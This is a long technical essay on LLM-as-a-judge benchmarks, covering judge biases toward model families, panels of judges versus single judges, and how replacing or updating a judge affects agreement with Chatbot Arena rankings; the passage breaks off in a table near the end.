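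Small gaps like those in the example are common on real leaderboards. In a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2, the median gap between neighbours is 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps are smaller than the average lift of 6.7 points reported by Awuni and colleagues. They offer this only as a comparison of size, since their lift and AlpacaEval's win rate are different quantities.

The scores in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset are similarly close. It covers 72 models, and eight of the nine gaps in its top ten are below three points. Athene-V2, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are within 0.2 points of one another. The judge was a GPT-4 model, so the top ten can illustrate how favouring OpenAI's models could affect the ranking. If the judge had given them five extra points, removing those points would still leave o1-mini first and o1-preview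 second, but GPT-4 Turbo would fall from seventh to ninth or lower, behind Qwen 2.5 72B and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has shown that this judge favoured OpenAI's models by that much, so the example only shows which places on the leaderboard would be vulnerable if it had.

### Judges also favour and penalise other developers' models

A benchmark could ignore every verdict in which a judge grades its own developer's models, or use a judge from a company that has no model in the ranking. Either would remove the judge's direct preference for its own family but not its other preferences. In the six-model example, the ranking would change in the same way if the five points went to a developer with no connection to the judge.

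Such preferences can be large, as GPT-6 Luna's tilt towards Anthropic's models in Han and Kim's study shows.

Judges also differ in how they score style and length, which can help or hurt whole model families. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Style bias was the strongest, at 0.10 to 0.76 depending on the judge, and most of it favoured text with headings and lists over plain prose. Bias towards an answer's position was at most 0.04. A developer whose models format their answers heavily could therefore gain from several other companies' judges.

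Llama and two Gemini judges favoured longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). All the judges usually recognised when a shorter answer was incomplete, so the preference for length wasn't just a preference for complete answers. If a benchmark replaced a Gemini judge with Claude Sonnet 4, models that write long answers would probably rank lower, even if the ranking included no Google or Anthropic models.

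A judge could also favour another developer's model if that model was trained on answers written by a model related to the judge. Developers sometimes train models on another company's output, and the new model may pick up the style of those answers. Excluding the judge's own family would not catch this bias.

A developer checking a judge for bias should compare its verdicts with human votes separately for each model family in the ranking. The developer should also allow for the judge's decisiveness, which can look like favouritism.

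## Do panels of judges agree better with the Arena than one good judge?

In several studies, panels have agreed with Chatbot Arena slightly better than the best single judge did. But in Han and Kim's 2026 study, a majority vote of five judges agreed with voters less well than two of those judges did individually. A panel reduces the biases on which its members differ, but not the biases they all share.

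### Why averaging should help

Suppose a GPT judge, a Claude judge and a Gemini judge each add five points to the win rates of their own developer's models. Averaging the three judges' results adds 1.7 points to each model family, so none of the three gains on the others. But a Llama model loses 1.7 points relative to all three, because the panel has no judge from Meta. The choice of judges can therefore affect the ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that balanced the model families.

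More generally, suppose each judge's errors in the models' win rates have a standard deviation of δ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The errors in the average of k judges then have a standard deviation of

δ × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)

If δ is 8 points for each judge, close to what Gera and colleagues measured for many judges, a panel of three with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 4.6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, three judges reduce it only to 6.2 points, and even an unlimited number can't get it below 5.1. If all the judges make the same errors, the panel's δ stays at 8 points.

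### Three small judges against GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built a panel from three small models by different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For each Arena-Hard prompt, each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline model's answer, using the original judge prompt and a five-point scale. The team averaged the three scores, because three judges often had no clear majority, and compared the resulting ranking with the overall Arena ranking.

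| Judge | Pearson correlation between rankings | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.817 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.817 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.883 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.883 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small judges | 0.917 | 0.778 |

A Pearson correlation between two lists of ranks equals their Spearman correlation. The values fit a ranking of nine models. If there were nine, the panel reversed the Arena's order for four of the 36 pairs, Haiku for five and GPT-4 for six, so the panel's lead over its best members comes from about one pair of models.

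Pooling explains only part of the larger gap between the panel and GPT-4. Haiku and GPT-3.5 each agreed with the Arena better than GPT-4 did, even as single judges, and switching from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 accounts for more than half of the panel's advantage in tau. GPT-4 was also an unusually weak baseline in this test. It ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while voters ranked that version fourth. Gao and colleagues later found the opposite order, with GPT-4 Turbo agreeing with the Arena far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

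The panel has a clearer advantage in price. At the time, its three members together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. Verga and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes Command R.

They also tested how well the panel judged correctness, by asking whether answers to factual questions matched reference answers. The panel agreed with human annotators slightly better than any single judge on two of three datasets, and slightly less well than Haiku on the third. The best single judge was Haiku on two datasets and Command R on the other, so a developer using the panel would have had the best result or close to it each time without knowing which judge to pick.

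### Combining the two best judges

Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges for Arena-Hard-Auto. The table compares the pair with the best single judge on each measure.

| Measure | Best single judge | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 91.5% |
| Separability | 87.4% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 89.5% |
| Spearman | 0.952 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.965 |
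| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.064 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.065 |

The combination is the best or almost the best on every measure, and neither judge is on its own. But the gains are small. If confidence agreement covers the 163 pairs that the Arena separates, a difference of 0.6 percentage points is one pair. The rise in Spearman correlation means a model's benchmark rank typically differs from its Arena rank by 1.5 places instead of 1.8. With 20 models, chance could easily produce differences this size.

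The comparison also favours the panel, because its members were the two best of the four judges that Li and colleagues tested on these 20 models. A developer without Arena votes wouldn't have known to leave out Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and the published comparison doesn't include a panel of all four.

Some of the gain may come from the extra verdicts rather than from differences between the judges. Two judges produce twice as many verdicts per model, which can narrow the confidence intervals and raise separability even if both judges have the same biases. Confidence agreement can also rise, because fewer pairs score 0. A fairer test would give GPT-4 Turbo twice as many prompts and compare its ranking with the panel's.

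### Committees made up of the evaluated models

Two other methods choose their judges from the models they rank, so the panel changes as better models appear.

In *Auto-Arena*, a language model writes the questions, and two competing models answer them, criticise each other's answers and ask each other follow-up questions. A committee of the five models that currently rank highest, excluding the two competitors and any others from their families, judges the whole exchange. Each member gives a verdict, then reads the other members' verdicts and may change its own. A majority vote decides the winner. Each model meets only a few opponents of similar strength, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking.

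The Spearman correlation with the English Arena ranking was 0.917 on nine models and 0.921 on 15. Without the discussion among judges, the correlation on nine models fell slightly to 0.883, equivalent to two more swaps between neighbouring models. The discussion also raised the rate at which two judges agreed from 53% to 64%. Judges who read one another's verdicts may simply conform, which makes their errors more alike, so the higher agreement isn't in itself evidence of better judgment.

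*Auto-Arena* doesn't show that five judges are better than one, because it doesn't test its method with a single judge. The benchmarks it compares itself with differ in their questions and debate format as well as their judges. When the committee graded only the models' first answers, without the debate, its correlation was 0.867, almost the same as the 0.857 that *Auto-Arena* reports for Arena-Hard with GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge.

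*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which every evaluated model also acts as a judge. The system starts with six models that judge one another's answers, then adds the rest one at a time. To place a new model, the existing models compare it with the model in the middle of the ranking, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. Once it has a rough position, they compare it more closely with its neighbours. On the MT-Bench questions, this takes about 521,000 verdicts, compared with 2.2 million if every model judged every pair.

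Using a Bradley-Terry fit to give more weight to verdicts from higher-ranked models raised the correlation with the Arena from 0.949 to 0.957 on the MT-Bench questions. The overall Spearman correlation was 0.957 for 15 models, 0.967 for 30 and 0.974 for 66.

Unlike *Auto-Arena*, this study compares its panel directly with single judges. On the MT-Bench questions, the correlation was 0.815 with Llama 3 70B, 0.930 with Gemma 2 27B, 0.938 with Qwen2 70B and 0.956 with the full panel. Llama and Gemma tended to vote for themselves and for other models in their series, a bias that a varied panel should reduce. But the panel and Qwen2 both placed models an average of one place from their Arena ranks, so the panel's higher correlation means it made fewer large errors. Yin and colleagues also name GPT-4o as a single judge, but their main table omits its result, so the table doesn't show whether the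 panel beats a strong closed judge.

Yin and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with several judges generally agree better with the Arena than benchmarks with one. PRD, an earlier method with five judges, is an exception in their results. It has a correlation of 0.851 on 15 models, compared with 0.921 for AlpacaEval 2, which has one judge. MixEval, which checks answers against known solutions, reaches 0.965 on 66 models, close to the panel's 0.974. The choice of questions may therefore matter as much as the number of judges.

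*Decentralized Arena* also selects its questions by consensus. It keeps the questions whose rankings are closest to the average ranking over all questions, as judged by the models themselves. This removes questions that produce erratic results, but it could also remove questions on which a few judges notice something the others miss. The selection doesn't use Arena votes, so the high correlation is still evidence that the models' consensus resembles voters' preferences.

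### Errors that all the judges share

The majority vote of the five judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* agreed with the Arena less well than two of its members, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did on their own. The panel was unbalanced, with three judges from Anthropic, but the judges' biases suggest that a better balance would have solved only part of the problem. For each developer's models, the table shows the difference between the judges' results and the voters', averaged over the five judges.

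| Evaluated models | Lowest and highest bias among the five judges | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.110 to +0.245 | +0.041 |
| Google | −0.114 to +0.155 | +0.068 |
| OpenAI | −0.074 to +0.125 | +0.027 |
| Mistral | −0.159 to −0.066 | −0.122 |
| Alibaba | −0.190 to −0.032 | −0.120 |

The judges disagree widely about Anthropic's models, so averaging their ratings cancels most of the bias. All five judges rate the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than voters do, so the average still puts each about 12 points below the voters' rating. Voters ranked both models in the middle of the nine, and a judge that only exaggerated or blurred voters' preferences should barely change the ratings of models there. The lower ratings are therefore probably due to something in these models' answers. They may be correct, if the answers contained mistakes that voters missed, but they would still make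 the panel's ranking a worse prediction of the Arena's.

#### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine models contains. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the most common label.

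For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is high if they fail on the same items. The effective number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. The formula comes from the same calculation as the standard deviation of an average, and it has a ceiling of one divided by the correlation. At 0.391, no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones, and five judges are already worth almost two.

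The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On two other inference datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best judge.

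Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Judges from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the most correlated errors, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the effective number of independent judges to 1.94.

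#### What this means for Arena rankings

The 2.18 figure comes from a language-inference task, not from Arena battles. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, and found an effective number of 1.99. That task is closer to what an Arena judge does, but it uses fixed labels instead of user votes.

Errors that judges share on single items also don't necessarily spoil a ranking, because the order hardly changes if those errors help every model equally often. Conversely, judges that rarely fail on the same prompts can still all give the same model a few undeserved wins. Their errors then look almost independent, but the panel ranks that model too high. To estimate how many independent judges a benchmark has, a developer would therefore need to apply the formula to the judges' biases towards each model, and measuring those biases requires human votes.

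Judges do share some biases. Gera and colleagues found that most of their judges ranked Athene-70B well above its place in the Arena, so a panel of those judges would probably do the same.

Unanimous verdicts can mislead for the same reason. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the voters who disagreed probably had unusual preferences, but agreement among these twelve judges is still much weaker evidence of a voter's choice than agreement among twelve independent judges would be.

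*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, similarly found that a majority vote of eight judges matched people's choices about as often as the best single judge. In one comparison, the panel scored 47.87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.14%. In another, the panel scored 50.43% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.32%. A small Qwen judge trained on human preferences did better than the panel.

### Weighting judges without human labels

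A panel could also give better judges more influence instead of counting them all equally. The difficulty is finding out which judges are better without human votes. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate this from the verdicts themselves. They extend the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter γ for each judge:

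P(judge k prefers model A to model B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(k) × (s(A) − s(B))))

All judges share the same model scores s, but each has its own γ, which sets how strongly it responds to a difference in scores. If A leads B by 1, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, a judge with a γ of 1 prefers A 73% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.05 chooses almost at random.

The fitting procedure finds the scores and γ values that make the recorded verdicts most likely. A judge whose verdicts consistently fit the common ranking gets a high γ and more influence on the scores, while one whose verdicts look random gets a γ near zero and has little effect. Doubling every γ and halving every score would give the same probabilities, so the team fixes the scale by requiring the γ values to multiply to 1.

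Xu and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena conversations from 20 early models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, with ten language models as judges. The Spearman correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.970 when all judges counted equally and 0.996 with the estimated weights. The sum of squared rank differences therefore fell from 40 to 6, and three swaps between neighbouring models would give a sum of 6.

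The weighted correlation is the highest any of these panels reached with the Arena, but the models differed greatly in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third to first, which Xu and colleagues present as a correction. However, GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with a confidence interval of about ±0.21, so either model could be first.

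In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the Spearman correlation with the weighted method's own full-data ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. This shows that the method can recover its own result from fewer judges. The test did not use human votes as the reference, so it doesn't show that weighting improves agreement with people.

Weighting helps most when the judges differ greatly in quality. In that test, γ ranged from 0.046 to 3.511, so ignoring the worst judge removed a lot of noise. Kohli's nine judges were more alike, with error rates between 28% and 36%. Weighting them by accuracy raised the panel's result on the main dataset by only 0.2 points, even though the weights came from the correct labels. Across four datasets, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges.

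#### When most judges share a bias

The method assumes that judges make independent errors once the model allows for the scores and γ. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave shared biases to future work. They also describe γ as a judge's strength relative to the ranking the method has learned, not as a measure of correctness.

Suppose voters slightly prefer model A to model B, but four of five judges prefer B because it uses more headings and lists. The fit will rank B above A. The fifth judge, which agrees with voters, contradicts the fitted ranking on this pair, so its γ falls. If the four judges share the same preference across many pairs, the method will reduce the influence of the one judge that predicts the Arena best. Collecting more verdicts will narrow the confidence intervals without correcting the order.

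Han and Kim's judges show how this could happen with Arena battles. Three of the five raised the Claude models that voters had ranked last, while Haiku and Flash-Lite lowered them. A method that relies on agreement among judges could give those three more weight than the two that best matched the voters' ranking.

### When a panel is the better choice

Whether a panel helps depends on which single judge the developer would otherwise use. The table compares each of three panels with the average of its members and with its best member. The studies use different measures and models, so only values in the same row are comparable.

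| Panel | Measure | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small judges (Verga and colleagues) | Kendall's tau | 0.709 | 0.730 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini (Li and colleagues) | Spearman | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.965 |
| Five recent judges (*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*) | Kendall's tau | 0.656 | 0.889 | 0.778 |

All three panels agreed with the Arena better than their average member did. In Han and Kim's study, a developer who picked one of the five judges at random could have ended up with GPT-6 Luna, whose tau was only 0.167. The panel did better than that, but a developer who already knew that Haiku agreed well with voters would have lowered agreement by adding the other four judges.

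A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a good judge orders 80% of closely matched pairs of models as voters do, and a poor judge orders them at random. A majority vote of three judges then gives these results:

| Members | One member chosen at random | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three good judges with independent errors | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Three good judges with the same errors | 80% | 80% | 80% |
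| Two good judges and one poor judge | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| One good judge and two poor judges | 60% | 80% | 65% |

With two good judges and one poor one, the poor judge decides the result only when the good judges disagree. Such a panel is as accurate as a good judge, whether or not the good judges share errors, and the developer doesn't need to know which judge is poor. When Han and Kim required two judges to agree, the result was similar, since all of the gain in precision came from removing Luna's wrong conclusions.

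A panel of one good judge and two poor ones still does better than chance, but much worse than the good judge alone. A poor judge with a consistent bias would do more harm than one that guesses, especially if the other poor judge shared the bias. The two would then outvote the good judge on the same pairs every time.

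## Does a validity claim survive when the judge is replaced or updated?

A benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena applies only to the judge used to measure it, so changing the judge requires a new measurement. Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0 appears to lack one. LMArena changed the prompts, the judges and the baseline model in that version, but it still supports its claim of agreement with voters by citing measurements of version 0.1.

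### Arena-Hard v2.0 has new judges but old evidence

Version 2.0 came out in spring 2025, and anyone can browse its verdicts in LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*.

| | Version 0.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 hard prompts | 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 |
| Baseline | gpt-4-0314 | Apparently o3-mini |
| Agreement with the Arena | 90.9% with the overall English ranking | No known figure |

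The details of version 2.0's prompts and judges come from a summary of the project page. The evidence that its baseline is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, is less direct. A GitHub script (2026) for running version 2.0 uses o3-mini as the baseline, and the model scores exactly 50, as a baseline must, in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*. An automated description of the script lists o3-mini as the judge too. If that is right, some people run version 2.0 with a third judge, one that LMArena didn't choose.

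LMArena said on the project page for version 0.1 that Arena-Hard-Auto had the highest correlation and separability among popular open-ended benchmarks, citing the paper by Li and colleagues. It kept the claim and citation for version 2.0. But the paper didn't test GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as a judge, and LMArena doesn't appear to have published measurements with either judge elsewhere.

Other sites have attached the old figure to the new judges. LLM Stats, which collects benchmark results, lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges alongside a 98.6% correlation with human rankings on its *Arena Hard* page, and repeats the figure on its *Arena-Hard v2* page. Li and colleagues obtained that figure with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, on the old prompts, in the most favourable of their comparisons.

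LMArena was more cautious in its reply to Singh and colleagues, calling their training experiment on Arena-Hard "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The two positions are compatible, because a benchmark can rank existing models much as voters do without showing that a newly trained model would win more votes. But the reply makes it harder to assume that the benchmark will agree with Chatbot Arena as closely under a new judge as it did under the old one.

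The closest available measurement is Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study of five open judges on the version 2.0 prompts. Tau was at most 0.51 when the judges compared all pairs. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 may do much better.

Even a direct measurement of version 2.0's agreement with the Arena wouldn't isolate the effect of changing judges, because the prompts and baseline changed too. LMArena could isolate it by having GPT-4 Turbo grade the version 2.0 answers and GPT-4.1 grade the version 0.1 answers, then comparing these two rankings and the two original ones with the Arena's.

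### Why agreement with the old judge is not enough

A developer without new votes might compare the new judge with the old one. If the old judge agreed with voters and the new judge agrees with the old one, it seems to follow that the new judge agrees with voters.

The five-model example from earlier shows the problem. The Arena ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, and the old judge ranks them A, C, B, D, E, for a Spearman correlation of 0.9. Here are three possible rankings from a new judge:

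| New judge's ranking | Spearman with the old judge | Spearman with the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A, C, B, E, D | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C, A, B, D, E | 0.9 | 0.7 |

All three agree equally well with the old judge. The first corrects the old judge's mistake, the second adds an unrelated mistake, and the third moves C even further above its place in the Arena.

There is a general limit on how bad the result can be. Think of each ranking as an arrow, made by subtracting the average rank from every model's rank and scaling the result to length one. The correlation between two rankings is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle between the new judge and the Arena can't be larger than the angle between the Arena and the old judge plus the angle between the two judges. Taking the cosine of that sum gives

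lowest possible correlation = a × r − √((1 − a²) × (1 − r²))

where a is the old judge's correlation with the Arena and r is the correlation between the two judges. A correlation of 0.95 is an angle of 18.2 degrees. If both correlations are 0.95, the new judge can be up to 36.4 degrees from the Arena, which is a correlation of 0.805. With 20 models, that means a typical model is 3.6 places from its Arena rank, compared with 1.8 places at 0.95.

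| Old judge with the Arena | New judge with the old judge | Lowest possible correlation with the Arena | If the differences are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.941 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.719 | 0.855 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.620 | 0.810 |

The third column is a worst case, in which the new judge differs from the old one in exactly the way the old one differed from voters. This might happen if the old judge overrated long answers and the new judge overrated them more. If the new differences are unrelated to the old errors, the correlation is a × r, as in the last column. If they cancel the old errors, the new judge can agree with voters better than the old one did. The worst case may also be impossible when there are few models. In the five-model example, the formula gives 0.62, but no ranking that has a correlation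 of 0.9 with the old judge's ranking falls below 0.7.

Replacing the judge could greatly reduce Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement with Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking on version 0.1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.932 with the Arena's. If a replacement judge's ranking correlated with GPT-4 Turbo's at 0.95, its correlation with the Arena's could be as low as 0.77, about the same as Claude 3 Opus's in the 2024 comparison. If the old judge's correlation with the Arena were 0.95, the two judges' rankings would have to correlate at 0.991 or higher to guarantee that the new judge's correlation with the Arena was at least 0.90.

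Kendall's tau has a simpler limit, because reversed pairs can at most add up. If the old judge ranks 5% of model pairs in the opposite order from the Arena, and the new judge ranks 5% in the opposite order from the old judge, then the new judge differs from the Arena on at most 10%. Without ties, this means that if tau is 0.9 between the Arena and the old judge and 0.9 between the two judges, it is at least 0.8 between the Arena and the new judge.

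Choosing the replacement that agrees best with the old judge can also select for shared biases rather than agreement with Arena voters. If the old judge's correlation with the Arena is 0.95, a new judge that matched voters perfectly would correlate with the old one at only 0.95, while a copy with all the same biases would correlate at 1. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 Turbo come from the same developer, so they could agree partly because both favour OpenAI's models.

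### How a new judge can change the scores

A new judge can raise or lower every score equally, move scores closer together or further apart, or change some models' scores relative to others. Suppose voters clearly prefer model P to Q and Q to R, and every benchmark score has a confidence interval of ±1.5 points.

| | Old judge | All scores rise | Scores move closer together | R gains six points |
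|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 66 | 71 | 58 | 66 |
| Q | 62 | 67 | 56 | 62 |
| R | 58 | 63 | 54 | 64 |
| Kendall's tau with voters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pairs separated | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Confidence agreement | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the new judge rated the baseline's answers lower, every model's score could rise by the same amount. Scores from the two judges would then not be comparable, but the ranking wouldn't change. If the benchmark compares all pairs of models without a baseline, a Bradley-Terry fit can't show such a rise, because it uses only differences between models.

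The judges in the last two columns have the same confidence agreement, but more data would raise it only for the first. Four times as many prompts would make the intervals half as wide. The judge that moved the scores closer together would then separate all three pairs correctly, raising its confidence agreement to 1. The judge that favours R would confidently rank R above Q, and its confidence agreement would stay at 0.33. A developer who replaces a judge should therefore report a rank correlation as well as confidence agreement.

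Models' ranks can change a lot even when their answers stay the same. LMArena published the version 0.1 leaderboard with and without style control, using the same GPT-4 Turbo verdicts. Style control reverses the order of 16 of the 45 pairs among the ten models that rank highest without it. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from eighth to second, and o1-mini falls from first to fourth. A new judge that gave less weight to length and formatting could reorder the leaderboard in a similar way.

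### What happened when judges moved to a new version

Little direct evidence exists on how an update affects a judge's agreement with the Arena's ranking. Gera and colleagues found that agreement improved modestly from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3.1 70B when the judges scored answers. Three studies from 2026 examine updates in more detail, but none compares the resulting model rankings with the Arena's. One measures agreement with individual Arena votes. The other two use research proposals, chatbot answers and summaries, so their findings apply to the Arena only by inference.

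Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of the same judges score machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) contains the judge's assessments of criteria such as soundness and novelty, and w contains the weight it gives each one. The offset b makes the judge generally stricter or more lenient, and g turns the total into a score. Changing b shifts all the totals equally, but changing the direction of w can reverse the order of two proposals. If g becomes flatter, different proposals get nearly the same score.

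The proposals came from conference submissions between 2022 and 2026 that had soundness scores from human reviewers. The table shows each new version's average shift in standard deviations, where a positive number means the new version is stricter. It also compares tau between versions with tau between two runs of the same version, because a judge's scores vary even when nothing has changed.

| Judges | Average shift | Tau between versions | Tau between repeated runs (old, new) |
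|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +0.73 | 0.66 | not measured, 0.82 |

The newer Qwen judge was more lenient than the older one, the newer GPT judge was stricter, and Gemma's average shift was too small to distinguish from zero. In every row, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than repeated runs of either measured version did, so the update changed the order of proposals by more than run-to-run noise.

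#### A judge that stopped giving useful scores

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The failure was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the previous version's 0.87 with the same wording. When it reviewed code, its scores didn't collapse.

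An Arena-style judge could fail in a similar way by calling almost every comparison a tie while writing sensible explanations. The problem would be visible in the distribution of its verdicts, but not in a sample of its explanations.

The study's headline figure for Mistral, that 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed, is less certain. A later analysis in the same paper implies about 34%. For Gemma, the main results give 39%, but the later analysis implies about 52%. When nearly all proposals have the same score, the top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties.

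#### A changed order can be an improvement

Tau between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 was 0.51, far below the 0.70 and 0.82 for repeated runs, which suggests that the two versions ranked the proposals differently. Gemma 4 was also stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers rated lowest (+0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on those they rated highest (−0.43). Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign that the order changed, but it is weaker evidence because a judge that only spread its scores further apart could produce the same pattern.

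The new order was also closer to the human one. Gemma 4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open judges, including Gemma 3. A new judge that reorders an Arena-style leaderboard might likewise agree better with voters, but checking this requires comparing its ranking with their votes.

Giving both versions the same background facts reduced the gap between them by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that included zero. Irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. The background facts deliberately contained no evaluation, so expert notes on each proposal might have worked better. Still, the result suggests that a benchmark can't make a new judge behave like the old one just by adding context to the prompt.

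#### Individual scores and model rankings can change differently

Zhang and Yang compared the order of individual proposals, whereas an Arena-style benchmark ranks models by combining hundreds of verdicts. If the changes between judge versions are mostly random, two versions with a tau of 0.6 on proposals could have a much higher tau when ranking models.

A new judge can also change which model leads without changing the order of the individual answers. Suppose model A's two answers both score 6 and model B's score 3 and 8, so A leads by 6 to 5.5 on average. If a new judge raises B's scores to 4 and 10 and leaves A's unchanged, the answers stay in the same order, but B now leads by 7 to 6.

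### A compatibility test for new judges

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on a small, fixed set of items before using it. Their set had 48 proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The test takes about 200 calls and covers three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell good items from bad ones? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
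| Has the order changed more than it does between repeated runs? | Tau between versions is below tau for repeated runs of both versions | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Has the general level of scores changed? | The judges disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Calibrate the scores |

A developer can calibrate the scores by using the fixed items to learn how one judge's scores translate into the other's. This can help a team that accepts every proposal above a certain score. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, calibration reduced disagreement about which proposals to accept from 33% to 19% on a larger set. But it didn't change which proposals were in the top 30%, because the translation preserves the order of the scores.

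Zhang and Yang then tried the thresholds on two pairs of judges not used to develop them: GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Flash with V4 Pro. Both new judges could still tell sound from flawed proposals, and disagreement about acceptance was 12.5% and 16.7%, so the recommended action was to calibrate in both cases. But this trial applied only the first and third questions. On the same 48 items, tau between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs, so under the second question the right action would have been to rescore everything.

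Having the new judge grade every model on the leaderboard is also the better choice for a benchmark that claims to predict the Arena's order. All scores would then come from the same judge, but the developer would still need human labels to show that the new scores agree with voters.

The fixed items are better for detecting a change than for measuring its size. The shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations on the fixed items and 0.73 on the larger set, while Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the fixed items and 0.11 on the larger set. For judges that still worked properly, 24 items were usually enough to reach the same diagnosis as all 48, as long as they included both sound and flawed proposals.

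### Upgrades within a model family

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether upgrades make judges more accurate. It compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The tests included 1,997 Arena comparisons, so they measured agreement with Arena voters directly, but only on individual verdicts.

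| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
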